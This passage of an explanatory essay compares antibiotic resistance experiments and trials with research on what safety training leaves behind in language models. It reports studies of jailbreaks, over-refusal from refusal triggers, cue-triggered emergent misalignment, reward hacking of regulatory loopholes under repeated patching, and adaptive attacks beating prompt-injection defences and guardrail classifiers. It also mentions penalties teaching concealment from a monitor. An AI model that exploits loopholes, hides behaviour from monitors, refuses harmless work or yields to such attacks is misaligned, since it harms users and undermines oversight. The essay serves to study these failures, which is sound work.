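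Without the drug, the resistant strain declined relative to the susceptible strain at a steady rate, which measures its fitness cost. As the dose rose, this decline slowed and then became a gain. Gullberg and colleagues call the dose at which the two strains grow equally well the minimal selective concentration. It corresponds to the threshold *c*/*b*, since at this dose the drug slows susceptible cells just enough to cancel the fitness cost of resistance. For streptomycin it was a quarter of the minimum inhibitory concentration, and for tetracycline a hundredth. For ciprofloxacin it ranged from a tenth to 1/230, depending on the mutation.

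Resistant bacteria can take over a population with only a small growth advantage if it lasts. Suppose resistance slows growth by 2% per generation and a trace of antibiotic slows susceptible cells by 3%. The log-odds of resistance then rise by 0.01 per generation, so a strain that starts as one cell in 10,000 makes up half the population after about 920 generations. That would take about two weeks at the speed *Salmonella* grew in these cultures without the drug. Gullberg and colleagues confirmed that the advantage was the same whether resistant cells began as half of the mixture or as one in 10,000.

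They also grew 20 separate lines of susceptible *Salmonella* in a quarter of the inhibitory dose of streptomycin. After 400 generations, every line contained cells that could withstand more than eight times the original inhibitory dose. Resistance to ciprofloxacin developed more slowly in *E. coli*. After 500 generations at a tenth of the inhibitory dose, only five of 20 lines had more than 1% of cells with doubled resistance.

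Low doses may also favour resistance that is harder to get rid of. A high dose kills the competitors, so even a badly weakened resistant mutant can take over. At a low dose the competitors keep growing, and a mutant spreads only if its resistance slows its growth less than the drug slows theirs. Low doses therefore select the mutants that are least weakened by their resistance and so best able to compete when the drug is gone.

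*In Vivo Selection of Resistant E. coli after Ingestion of Milk* reports a similar effect in calves. Those that drank milk with traces of antibiotics carried a larger share of *E. coli* resistant to five drugs than those on clean milk. The milk contained 0.3 micrograms of tetracycline per millilitre, about a fiftieth of the concentration laboratories use to classify *E. coli* as resistant. The lowest concentration that selects for resistance varies widely between drugs. Stanton, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of antibiotic resistance at low antibiotic concentrations*, found that ciprofloxacin selected for a resistance marker at about the levels measured in the environment, while macrolide antibiotics did so only at concentrations ten to a hundred times higher.

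### Raising the dose as bacteria adapt

A fixed dose of an antibiotic stops selecting for greater resistance once all the bacteria can withstand it. Toprak, Veres and colleagues (2012), in *Evolutionary paths to antibiotic resistance under dynamically sustained drug selection*, avoided this problem with a device they called the morbidostat. Every 11 minutes, it measures how much a culture has grown and adds either plain medium or medium with drug. As the bacteria become more resistant, it gives them more drug to keep growth at about half its normal rate.

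In one experiment, researchers grew 15 populations of *E. coli*, five on each of three drugs, for about 20 days. The dose needed to halve growth rose roughly 1,680-fold for trimethoprim, 870-fold for chloramphenicol and 10-fold for doxycycline. Resistance to chloramphenicol and doxycycline rose smoothly, through mutations in many different genes. Trimethoprim resistance rose in steps, because most of its mutations had to occur in or beside the gene for the one enzyme that trimethoprim blocks.

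Although mutation is random, the steps were also surprisingly repeatable because selection favored only a few sequences of mutations. All five trimethoprim populations acquired four mutations affecting that enzyme, and two acquired the same four in the same order. When Toprak and colleagues shuffled the order of the mutations by computer, only 0.2% of the shuffled histories matched one another as well as the real ones did.

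Doctors don't dose patients the way a morbidostat doses bacteria, and the cultures had no immune system or other species from which to acquire genes. In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) added one feature of real infections, a dose that differs from place to place. They filled a tray measuring 120 by 60 centimetres with bands of jelly. The outer bands held no drug, the next held a few times the inhibitory dose, and each band further in held ten times more than the last. On film, *E. coli* spreads to the edge of a band and stops until a mutant crosses and fans out, then does the same at the next edge. The bacteria took ten days to overrun the central band, which held 3,000 times the original inhibitory dose of trimethoprim. With ciprofloxacin, they took 12 days to reach 20,000 times the inhibitory dose.

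In a second version of the tray, which bears on Fleming's advice to use enough antibiotic, the bacteria met the highest dose either directly or after a single intermediate band. None adapted directly from no drug to the highest dose. A moderate intermediate band allowed them to adapt, because partly resistant mutants multiplied there until one of them mutated again. An intermediate band that was too strong delayed them. A large enough jump in dose can therefore prevent resistance that a gradual rise would produce. Baym and colleagues did not intend the tray to simulate a patient, and bacteria in a patient rarely face such an abrupt jump, because drug levels differ between tissues and fall after the last pill.

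### Fitness costs that disappear

Resistance often made the bacteria in the tray grow less densely, especially with ciprofloxacin. Further mutations then restored growth without removing the resistance, which biologists call compensation. Baym and colleagues counted more than 500 such mutants in a single ciprofloxacin run and more than 50 in a trimethoprim run. Many of the ciprofloxacin mutants they tested had also become more resistant. Most of the mutants did not spread because their ancestors had already used up the food around them. When the researchers moved three of them ahead of the advancing front, these mutants grew at a dose that bacteria at the front could not survive.

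Compensation also happens in patients. In the countries with the most multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, more than 30% of the multidrug-resistant samples in one set carried mutations that offset the fitness lost by resisting rifampicin, a main tuberculosis drug.

Compensation lowers the fitness cost of resistance, so there is less reason to expect resistance to decline when doctors prescribe less. Gullberg and colleagues judged from the available data that reversal in whole communities would be slow or would not happen. They list other obstacles: some resistance never had a fitness cost, some resistance genes sit next to genes that are useful for other reasons, and traces of drug in the environment may offset any remaining fitness cost.

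### Resistance to one drug and weakness to another

A mutation that protects against one antibiotic sometimes makes the cell more vulnerable to a second, an effect called collateral sensitivity. Doctors might exploit this by switching between such drugs. *Alternating antibiotic treatments constrain evolutionary paths to multidrug resistance* tested this idea in the laboratory. With some pairs of drugs, bacteria adapted more slowly when the drugs alternated than when they faced only one, and they acquired mutations in different genes. To find out why, the researchers tested many mutants, each with a single resistance mutation, against other drugs. The average result helped to predict which pairs would slow adaptation.

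It matters which drugs are alternated, because resistance to one often brings resistance to another. In the morbidostat, every population that adapted to chloramphenicol also became more resistant to doxycycline, and vice versa, so alternating those two would gain little. Adapting to some other drugs neither raises nor lowers resistance to the rest. *Experimental evolution under colistin selection increases colistin minimum inhibitory concentration* used a smaller version of Baym's tray and detected no change in resistance to other drugs as *E. coli* adapted to colistin.

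### Healthy volunteers

The cleanest test in people was a Belgian trial in healthy volunteers, summarised in NEJM Clinician. Investigators randomly assigned 224 adults to one of two macrolides (azithromycin once a day for three days or clarithromycin twice a day for seven) or to a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew who was taking what. The researchers swabbed the volunteers' throats for streptococci, which normally live there harmlessly, and measured what share of these bacteria resisted macrolides.

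The resistant share rose by an average of 53 percentage points in the azithromycin group by day 4, and by 50 points in the clarithromycin group by day 8. Part of this early peak could be enrichment, so the later results are more informative. After six weeks, when the streptococci had had plenty of time to grow back, both groups still had a higher resistant share than the placebo group. The difference remained at six months, but by then 105 volunteers had dropped out.

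Azithromycin led to more resistance than clarithromycin, with the largest difference, 17 percentage points, at day 28. Clarithromycin, unlike azithromycin, selected for the *erm(B)* gene, which gives a high level of resistance. Abbott, which sold clarithromycin, sponsored and funded the trial, according to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Impact of azithromycin and clarithromycin therapy on pharyngeal carriage of macrolide-resistant streptococci*. This is a reason for some caution about the comparison between the drugs, but little reason to doubt the comparison with placebo, because Abbott's own drug did badly in it.

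### Mass treatment in Niger

Much larger trials have given azithromycin to all the young children in whole villages, most of them not ill at the time, to try to prevent deaths. *Mass azithromycin distribution for reducing childhood mortality in sub-Saharan Africa* (Keenan, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) reports the first of these, MORDOR, which covered 1,533 communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania. Twice a year for two years, health workers offered every child aged 1 to 59 months a single dose of azithromycin or placebo, depending on the community.

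Child deaths were 13.5% lower with azithromycin than with placebo. Most of the benefit came from Niger, where deaths were 18.1% lower. In the Nigerien placebo villages, 27.5 children per 1,000 died each year, so the drug prevented about five deaths per 1,000 children a year. The reductions in Malawi and Tanzania were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

Researchers measured resistance in 30 other Nigerien villages, randomised in the same way. Doan, Arzika and colleagues (2019) report in *Macrolide Resistance in MORDOR I* that after two years, 12.3% of the pneumococci in children's noses and throats resisted macrolides in treated villages, against 2.9% in placebo villages. They found no sign of extra resistance to other kinds of antibiotic. Doan, Worden and colleagues (2020) studied the effect of further rounds of treatment in *Selection of Macrolide and Non-Macrolide Resistance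 with Mass Azithromycin Distribution*. After three years, children in treated villages had 7.4 times as many macrolide resistance genes in their guts as children in placebo villages, and after four years they had 7.5 times as many. At three years they also had 2.1 times as many genes for resisting beta-lactams, the family that includes penicillin, but at four years that difference was no longer statistically significant. One drug can favour resistance to another if the same bacteria carry both kinds of gene.

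None of this visibly weakened the drug's effect on deaths. The reduction in deaths grew from 7% in MORDOR's first six months to 22% in its last six, though the trend could be due to chance. Still, the World Health Organization was worried enough about resistance to recommend treating only infants under one year, a restriction nobody had yet tested.

AVENIR, a second trial in Niger, divided 3,000 communities into three groups. One received azithromycin for all children aged 1 to 59 months, another received it only for infants, and the third received placebo. *Azithromycin to Reduce Mortality* (O'Brien, Arzika and colleagues, 2024) reports the deaths, and *Mass azithromycin distribution and antibiotic resistance in the gut and nasopharynx* (Doan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports resistance in 150 of the communities. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

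| Who received azithromycin | Deaths in that age group, compared with placebo | Macrolide resistance genes in the gut, compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| All children aged 1–59 months | 14% lower (7 to 22% lower) | 1.16 times as many (1.06 to 1.28) |
| Infants aged 1–11 months only | 6% lower (19% lower to 8% higher) | 1.04 times as many (0.94 to 1.15) |

Giving the drug only to infants did not measurably raise resistance, but it did not measurably reduce deaths either. Infant mortality was 17% lower in villages that also treated older children than in those that treated only infants, probably because treated siblings passed on fewer infections. Niger, Nigeria, Burkina Faso and Mali now treat the whole age range.

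The rise in resistance was much smaller in AVENIR than in MORDOR. Doan and colleagues think that other antibiotic use had already made resistance common in the placebo villages by then, which would shrink the difference. One gene, *ermF*, was still seven times as abundant where all children received azithromycin. Resistance might also have spread from treated villages to placebo villages and hidden part of the effect. Srivathsan, Arzika and colleagues (2025), in *Geographic spillover of antimicrobial resistance from mass distribution of azithromycin*, looked for such spread in the MORDOR data. Placebo villages with many treated neighbours had no more resistance than those with few, but the data covered only 15 placebo villages and could not rule out a near doubling.

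Most of these results come from counting resistance genes in pooled samples from children chosen regardless of illness, so they can't show how many infections later failed to respond to treatment. The researchers took the samples about six months after the last dose, so the differences long outlasted the drug. But the differences may not be permanent. Doan and colleagues' 2020 report cites evidence that resistance to azithromycin declines after mass distribution stops, which is more hopeful than Gullberg's view of reversal.

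### Whether patients should finish the course

For decades, doctors told patients to finish their antibiotics even if they felt better. According to the systematic review *Antibiotic duration for common bacterial infections*, this advice was meant to prevent both relapse and resistance, and health campaigns and school curricula repeated it. *Re-examining advice to complete antibiotic courses* describes the fear that stopping early would let the more resistant of the infecting bacteria survive and grow back, much as in Fleming's story of Mr. X. According to *When to Stop Antibiotics in the Critically Ill?*, this fear was based on theory, without empirical evidence.

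In 2017 Martin Llewelyn and colleagues argued in the BMJ that doctors should stop telling patients to always finish a course of antibiotics. They pointed out that many dangerous resistant bacteria live harmlessly in the gut or on the skin while a doctor treats a different infection, and that every extra day of treatment favours the resistant ones among them. Critics replied that patients can feel better before an infection has cleared and shouldn't have to judge for themselves when to stop.

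Randomised trials have shown fairly well whether short antibiotic courses cure infections as well as long ones. *Antibiotic Therapy Duration for Multidrug-Resistant Gram-Negative Bacterial Infections* concludes that three to seven days of treatment works as well as longer courses for many common infections, including simple urinary infections in women. It cites a systematic review of 315 trials. In 85% of them, the short course was not worse than the long one by more than a set margin. Yet *Short-course antibiotic therapy* (Sheppard, 2022) notes that long courses remain common.

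Other evidence suggests that short courses produce less resistance, though equal cure rates alone don't prove it. Blanquart cites several experiments in which longer treatment led to more resistance, and some in which total exposure, the average dose multiplied by the duration, predicted resistance best. Patients who take longer or repeated courses also carry more resistance afterwards, although sicker patients tend to get more treatment, which may explain part of the link. The Belgian volunteers had no infection, so all the resistance the researchers measured was in harmless bacteria. Their results also show that the number of days a drug is taken is a poor measure of exposure. The three-day drug, azithromycin, left more resistance than the seven-day one, probably because it stays in the body for much longer.

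Too little and too much treatment can both breed resistance, but in different bacteria. A weak dose gives the infecting bacteria an intermediate step toward resistance, like the one in Baym's tray, while a long course keeps selecting for resistance in bystander bacteria after the infection has gone. For most common infections, a full dose for fewer days reduces both risks. Tuberculosis is an important exception, because it takes months of treatment with several drugs, and stopping early lets resistant bacteria return.

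### Why the effect is so dependable

Antibiotics raised resistance in nearly every experiment described here, largely because resistant bacteria are usually present before treatment begins. In the MORDOR villages that received only placebo, nearly half the children had macrolide resistance genes in their gut samples. Azithromycin could therefore raise resistance by favouring bacteria that children already carried, without any new mutation.

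Bacteria also pass resistance on faithfully to their descendants. Toprak's team froze samples of their cultures every day, later regrew them, and found that resistance had risen from one day's sample to the next. If resistance had been a temporary reaction to the drug, the regrown bacteria would have lost it. Faithful inheritance also lets an advantage of 1% add up over hundreds of generations.

A large bacterial population is likely to produce a resistant cell even if it starts with none. If one cell in a billion becomes resistant by mutation in each generation, a culture of ten million cells produces a resistant mutant about once in 100 generations, and many such mutants die out by chance before they can spread. If the rate is one in a million, the same culture produces ten per generation. Gullberg and colleagues calculate that at such rates it hardly matters whether any resistant cells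 were present at the start. A human gut holds tens of trillions of bacteria, so even very rare mutations occur in it regularly. A large population helps much less when bacteria need several mutations at once to survive, which is probably why none in Baym's tray went straight from no drug to the highest dose.

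## Experiments on what safety training leaves behind in a model

Some bad behaviour survives safety training, as resistant bacteria survive an antibiotic. The training may never have reached the behaviour, or may have reduced it more slowly than other bad behaviour, so that it makes up a larger share of what remains (enrichment). The training may also have made the behaviour more common in absolute terms. Only this last outcome would justify rationing refusal training as doctors ration antibiotics.

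### Where the safety data did not reach

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early explanation of jailbreaks, tracing them to two weaknesses in how developers train models, neither of which involves selection. The first is competing objectives. A model learns to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to be safe, and a request can make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does, so a model picks up abilities that no refusal example covers. If a request relies on such an ability, the model may answer because it never learned to refuse in that setting.

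Wei and colleagues tested the idea by designing attacks around each weakness and trying them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the best models of the time. They used 32 harmful prompts from the developers' safety tests and 317 new ones. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts, including all 32 from the developers, who had already trained their models against such requests. The explanation is still useful, although the success rates are out of date.

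Mismatched generalisation is therefore a gap in safety training's coverage rather than resistance. Wei and colleagues expected the gap to widen in larger models unless safety training broadened along with their abilities.

### How harmless words come to trigger refusals

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied why this happens in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. One of their harmful examples asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Removing the harmful part leaves a question about how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. Xue and colleagues call such a harmless remainder a refusal trigger.

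Over-refusal then develops in four steps:

1. A training example pairs the whole harmful prompt with a refusal.
2. Training makes the refusal more probable given everything in the prompt. The loss doesn't distinguish "steal" from "filing cabinet" or "explain the steps", so the model can reduce it by linking any of them to refusal.
3. Few other examples pair filing cabinets with a helpful answer, so little in the data corrects the link.
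4. A user later asks an innocent question about a filing cabinet, and the model refuses.

To test this, the researchers extracted the triggers from a set of harmful training prompts and reworded them in stages. They then measured how often a version of Llama 3 with its original safety training removed refused them before and after new safety training.

| Harmless request | Refused before training | After training on refusals only | After training on refusals and general helpful examples |
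|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger itself | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content in other words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

After training on refusals only, the model refused almost everything. In the last column, which is more informative, refusals became less common as the wording moved away from the training prompts. One would expect this if the model had learned to recognize particular cues as well as harm.

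General helpful examples corrected over-refusal poorly, even in large numbers. With about 22,000 of them in the training data, the model refused 96% of a set of grade-school maths problems. When Xue and colleagues instead used 248 helpful examples built from the triggers, it refused 1%. The change also raised the share of harmful prompts the model answered in one test from 1.4% to 8.0%, compared with 86% before any safety training. The models were small and old, and the researchers detected refusals by looking for keywords, so these rates are rough.

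Over-refusal can persist even when the training data label harmless lookalikes correctly. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain this with the gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the model's internal settings. For one harmless request, let *m* be the logarithm of the model's probability of refusing divided by its probability of giving the right helpful answer. A small training step on harmful examples changes it by approximately:

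$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}})\cdot \bar g_{\text{harm}}$$

Here *η* is the step size and *ḡ*ₕₐᵣₘ is the average gradient from the harmful examples. The other two terms are the gradients that would come from teaching the model to refuse this request or to answer it. The value of *m* rises if learning to refuse harmful prompts has more in common with learning to refuse this request than with learning to answer it. In Llama 2, Chen and colleagues found that gradients from harmful examples were much alike, so their effects added up. The gradients from harmless lookalikes varied more and did less to offset those effects.

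Like the replicator account of reinforcement learning, this equation follows a ratio of probabilities, but the cause is different. In the replicator account, an answer spreads because it receives more reward than other answers to the same prompt. Here nobody rewards refusing the harmless request, and the refusal becomes more likely as a by-product of training on other prompts. This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that happened to accompany the right response during training. The safeguard does cause over-refusal to spread, but over-refusal lets nothing harmful through. Its nearest medical counterpart is the damage an antibiotic does to harmless gut bacteria.

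Proper and needless refusals may be closely linked inside a model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) identified distinct internal patterns for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with a crime or declining because a question is incomplete. Strengthening any of these patterns increased both proper and needless refusals.

Still, developers can reduce over-refusal without giving less safety training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on bare statements of refusal with models trained only on the reasons for refusing. The models trained on reasons refused fewer harmless requests at every safety set size tested, from 256 to 2,048 examples. In the medical analogy, the type of training data corresponds to the choice of drug, and the number of examples to the dose.

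According to *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026), some guardrail classifiers also learn a shortcut, treating the wording of a refusal as a sign that an answer is harmless. One set of training data had no examples of harmful answers worded as refusals, and in another, such examples made up 0.58% of refusals. All seven classifiers tested made mistakes of this kind. An attacker could exploit this weakness, but it comes from a gap in the training data and would exist even if nobody had ever attacked the classifier.

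### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Refusal triggers show safety training spreading too widely, but experiments on emergent misalignment show that corrective training can also fail to spread widely enough. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

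In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three proposed remedies. The first mixes harmless examples into the bad data. The second trains the model on helpful and harmless answers afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the bad examples that makes the behaviour look requested, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. All three worked well on standard test questions. The researchers then added cues that resembled the training data, such as a mention of the sea or an instruction to format the answer as code.

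| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous fish recipes (20%) mixed with harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4 to 8.7% on three questions |
| Insecure code (20%) mixed with helpful answers | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code (20%) mixed with helpful answers | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 helpful answers after training on insecure code | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |
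| Inoculation against a Hitler persona | GPT-4.1 | 6% | 13% |

The fish recipes show how mixing produces this result. Every recipe with fish was poisonous and every other recipe was safe. A model that misbehaved everywhere would give the safe recipes a low probability and so do badly in training, whereas a model that misbehaved only around fish would fit all the data. The trained model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make money quickly, but it gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

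This looks a little like selection, since the harmless data removed the general form of the misbehaviour and left a form that appears only with a cue. But the poisonous recipes taught that form throughout, and the harmless ones only limited how far it spread. The insecure-code results also suggest that the cued form became a larger share of the misbehaviour without becoming more common. In earlier work, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers 20% of the time without coding cues and 65% with them. The prompts may not match exactly, but mixing seems to have lowered both rates, the uncued rate much more.

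Further training on helpful answers left less misalignment behind. As the number of examples rose from 100 to 10,000, misaligned answers became rarer both with and without the cue. The remaining 0.41% came from two of the eight test questions. This is a failure to generalise, because the helpful examples were ordinary chat and the cue made the test look like coding. In a 2025 study that Dubiński and colleagues discuss, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a larger gap of the same sort. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained when the model was tested as an agent.

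Inoculation produced the result that looks most like a true increase. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, along with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked its name in that format, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation brought this close to zero in most of the retrained models, but the rate was almost 100% when the researchers repeated the inoculation instruction in the test. Some instructions with the opposite meaning, and some that shared only a few words with the original, also brought the persona back.

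Whether this made the model worse overall depends on how often the cue comes up. Suppose a model without inoculation claims to be Hitler in 31% of conversations that use the format, whether or not the cue appears. If an inoculated model does so only when the cue appears, and every time it does, it would be worse only if the cue appeared in more than 31% of those conversations. A developer who controls the instructions given to the model could keep the cue well below that rate. But nobody knows all the cues, so a clean test result may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in unusual conversations. A second inoculation instruction worked better, and the persona returned only with wording very close to that instruction.

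The choice of training answers also matters. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation instruction 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training answers included their reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers removed it. All these experiments used small amounts of supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show what full reinforcement learning would do.

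Experiments that train models against a monitor raise the more direct concern that penalties can teach concealment.

### Loopholes under repeated patching

Reinforcement learning over many rounds is closer to the repeated use of an antibiotic. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two come from real regulations with their later amendments removed, 20 are synthetic, and 20 retell the synthetic ones in invented worlds. In each round, a language model proposes strategies for scoring well under the rules, and a simulator computes the results. When a strategy exploits a loophole, the researchers' system adds a rule, called a patch, that forbids it. Strategies that break a patch get no reward, and training favours the highest-scoring of the rest.

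This experiment involved reward-seeking under patches rather than refusal training. Nobody taught the model to decline anything, and the patches forbade particular strategies without changing what the model was rewarded for.

With training, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that real regulators had later closed. The same model, given the same kind of growing patch list but without updating its weights, found 43%. Multiplying the penalties in the rules by up to 20 delayed the first discovery but barely changed the total number found. A larger penalty worked in the earlier example of disguised violations because the monitor still caught one in ten, but it has no effect on a strategy that obeys the letter of the rules and so incurs no penalty.

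Liu and colleagues extended five of the historical systems from 10 rounds to 100. New loopholes kept appearing, and the final totals ranged from 12 to 65 per system. Later strategies often used the same mechanism as earlier ones but sounded more compliant with the patches. In the drug patent and credit card systems, for instance, the model adapted its wording to each patch but kept the underlying exploit. Many patches had banned a visible form of the exploit without fixing the rule that made it worthwhile.

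Of the results so far, this is the most like resistance. The patches eliminated obvious versions of a strategy, and versions that got around the patches survived. But the total number of loopholes is cumulative and can't fall, so it is poor evidence of a true increase. Other figures suggest a decline. The best score came at the start or one round later in two systems, and by round 50 in all five. In the last round, no strategy passed the checks in four of the systems, and 17% passed in the fifth. The compliant-looking loopholes probably made up a larger share of a shrinking number of successes, which is enrichment. Showing more than that would require round-by-round counts and an equally long run without patches.

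SocioHack also shows the kind of gap in refusal training that Wei and colleagues described. Models often refused when researchers asked them outright for loopholes in realistic rules. They almost never refused when asked to maximise a score, even though the strategies they produced also exploited loopholes.

### Safety training that carries over to new attacks

If training against some attacks favoured others, models should do badly on attacks they had not seen. Consistency training gives some of the best evidence that they need not. The idea is to make a model respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start with two copies of a model and keep one of them, the teacher, unchanged. The teacher sees the plain harmful request *x*, which it already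 refuses. The other copy, the student, sees the disguised request *x̃* and writes an answer *y*. For each piece *yₜ* of that answer, training compares how probable the two copies find it:

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde x) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

A large positive value means that the disguise has made the student more likely than the teacher to write this piece, and training reduces that likelihood. In an older version of the method, the teacher writes refusals in advance and the student is trained to imitate them. In the new version, the student learns from its own current answers, so training addresses the mistakes it is making at the time.

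Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. The success rates of disguised versions of the test requests fell from 32%, 38% and 36% before training to 0%, 0% and 1% after it. They then trained a separate attacker against each model, rewarding it for getting harmful answers. On requests held back from its training, the attacker succeeded about 97% of the time against the original models, about 5% against models with the older kind of consistency training, and almost never against those with the new kind.

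No hard-to-stop form of attack took over when training stopped the easy ones, or at least this attacker did not find one. The attacker was a fairly small model with a fixed amount of training, and a stronger one might do better. How much general ability the defended models lost also depended on the training method. One of them fell to single-digit accuracy on three tests after the older training but kept much more of its ability after the new kind.

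Han and colleagues gave each model one round of training, whereas Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, used repeated rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model, trained several candidate replacements on the attacks that succeeded, and kept the best one. A candidate qualified only if it was safer than the current model and, within a small tolerance, followed instructions and answered harmless requests as well as the original model. They stopped when no candidate qualified, which happened after one to three successful rounds for each of the four models.

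An attack method not used in the training succeeded 86.0% of the time on average before the first round and 31.5% after the last. The models still answered most harmless requests. The rate at which they did so rose by two or three percentage points for two models and fell by 2.8 points for the other two. No model had a higher failure rate on any of the four safety tests.

Enrichment still occurred. For one model, Ministral, the success rate of attacks similar to the training data fell from 85.2% to 2.6%, while that of the unfamiliar method fell from 100% to 27.7%. Although both kinds of attack succeeded much less often by the end, the unfamiliar method went from being 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the familiar attacks to almost 11 times as likely.

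Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, did find a small true increase in harmfulness for one type of attack. They trained a defender on successful attacks, tested it on five families of attack it had not seen, and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing its harmful content was. The average score fell by 43.2%, but for requests translated into less common languages it rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on one of the two sets of prompts. The researchers attribute this rise to training slightly weakening safety across languages. That would be a side effect on an ability the training neglected, and selection for attacks that escape the defender would not be needed to explain it.

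The defender also refused more harmless requests involving fiction or role play, although it refused none of 100 ordinary ones. The attacks it had trained on included fictional framings, so these may have come to trigger refusals.

Protection was also weaker against PAIR, an attack method that revises its request after each refusal. PAIR's harm score fell by only 20 to 28%. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained only single-turn attacks, so it is another failure to generalise.

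### The missing experiment

None of these studies tracks every type of failure through many rounds of refusal training. Zheng and colleagues come closest, but their procedure discards any candidate that fails to improve safety on its validation prompts, so the final result might not show that a round had made a model worse. Their unfamiliar attack is a fairer test because it did not affect which candidates they kept, but they ran only three rounds at most.

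A better experiment would start with identical copies of one model. One copy would go through perhaps 20 rounds of refusal training, each aimed at the failures of the round before. A second would get the same amount of training on ordinary helpful examples, to show the effect of further training alone. A third would get all the refusal examples at once, to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of quantity. After every round, researchers would test all the copies on the same prompts, including disguised requests, other languages, long conversations, agent tasks and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They would keep the attacks fixed across rounds, so that stronger attacks could not explain a rise in failures, and publish the number of failures of each type, not just a total or an average.

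| Explanation | Easy failures | Hard failures | Hard failures compared with the copy that had no refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not reach the hard failures | Fall | Stay about level | About the same |
| Enrichment | Fall quickly | Fall slowly | Fewer |
| True increase | Fall | Rise | More |

For each type of failure, the test would need about 2,300 prompts per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. Markasserithodi and colleagues used 100 prompts from each of their two sets, which is enough to detect large changes but not to rule out small ones.

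Two additions would sharpen the comparison with antibiotics. After the last round of refusal training, researchers could continue with ordinary training and see whether the hard failures became rarer again, which would suggest that they carry a fitness disadvantage under ordinary training. Researchers could also run the experiment twice, once training the model to imitate refusals and once using reinforcement learning. If selection explains the hard failures, they should increase mainly under reinforcement learning, and mainly where the grader misses them.

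## Experiments that set attackers against defences over many rounds

The morbidostat gave bacteria more of a drug whenever they adapted to it. In the closest AI experiments, an attacker keeps revising its attacks while the defence either stays fixed or trains on them. Attackers beat most of the fixed defences, but defences that kept training usually became harder to beat, even with attacks they had not trained on.

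### Fixed defences and persistent attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but such tests often use a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr's group used adaptive attackers, which propose an input, see how well it worked, and use the result to propose a better one. These attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Attack success rose from as little as 1% to above 95% for two defences that add instructions to the model's prompt, and from 2% to 96% for one that trains the model on known attacks.

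Human attackers did even better than software. More than 500 people entered an online contest, and on a subset of the scenarios they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the contestants because it pools everyone's efforts.

These success rates are a poor guide to how long a defence would last in practice. The researchers gave the attackers plenty of computing power and chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, to find out whether anyone could break it at all. A defence that takes attackers 80 days to beat is far more useful than one that takes two days, but both would fail this test. Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

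If defences selected for resistant attacks as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, the attacks that beat a defended model should differ from those that beat an undefended one. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference in type for the three prompt-based defences. The defences stopped particular inputs, but other attacks of the same types still worked. This counts against the idea that defences breed new kinds of attack. The defences were more like a drug to which most of the bacteria were already resistant.

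One of the other defences, MELON, did lead to an attack designed specifically for it. MELON runs the model twice and compares the runs for signs of injected instructions. An automated attacker that knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of the design, it soon found a way to exploit the comparison and succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore helped a little, but a defence like this held in reserve would still have failed about three times in four.

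### What attackers learn from failed attempts

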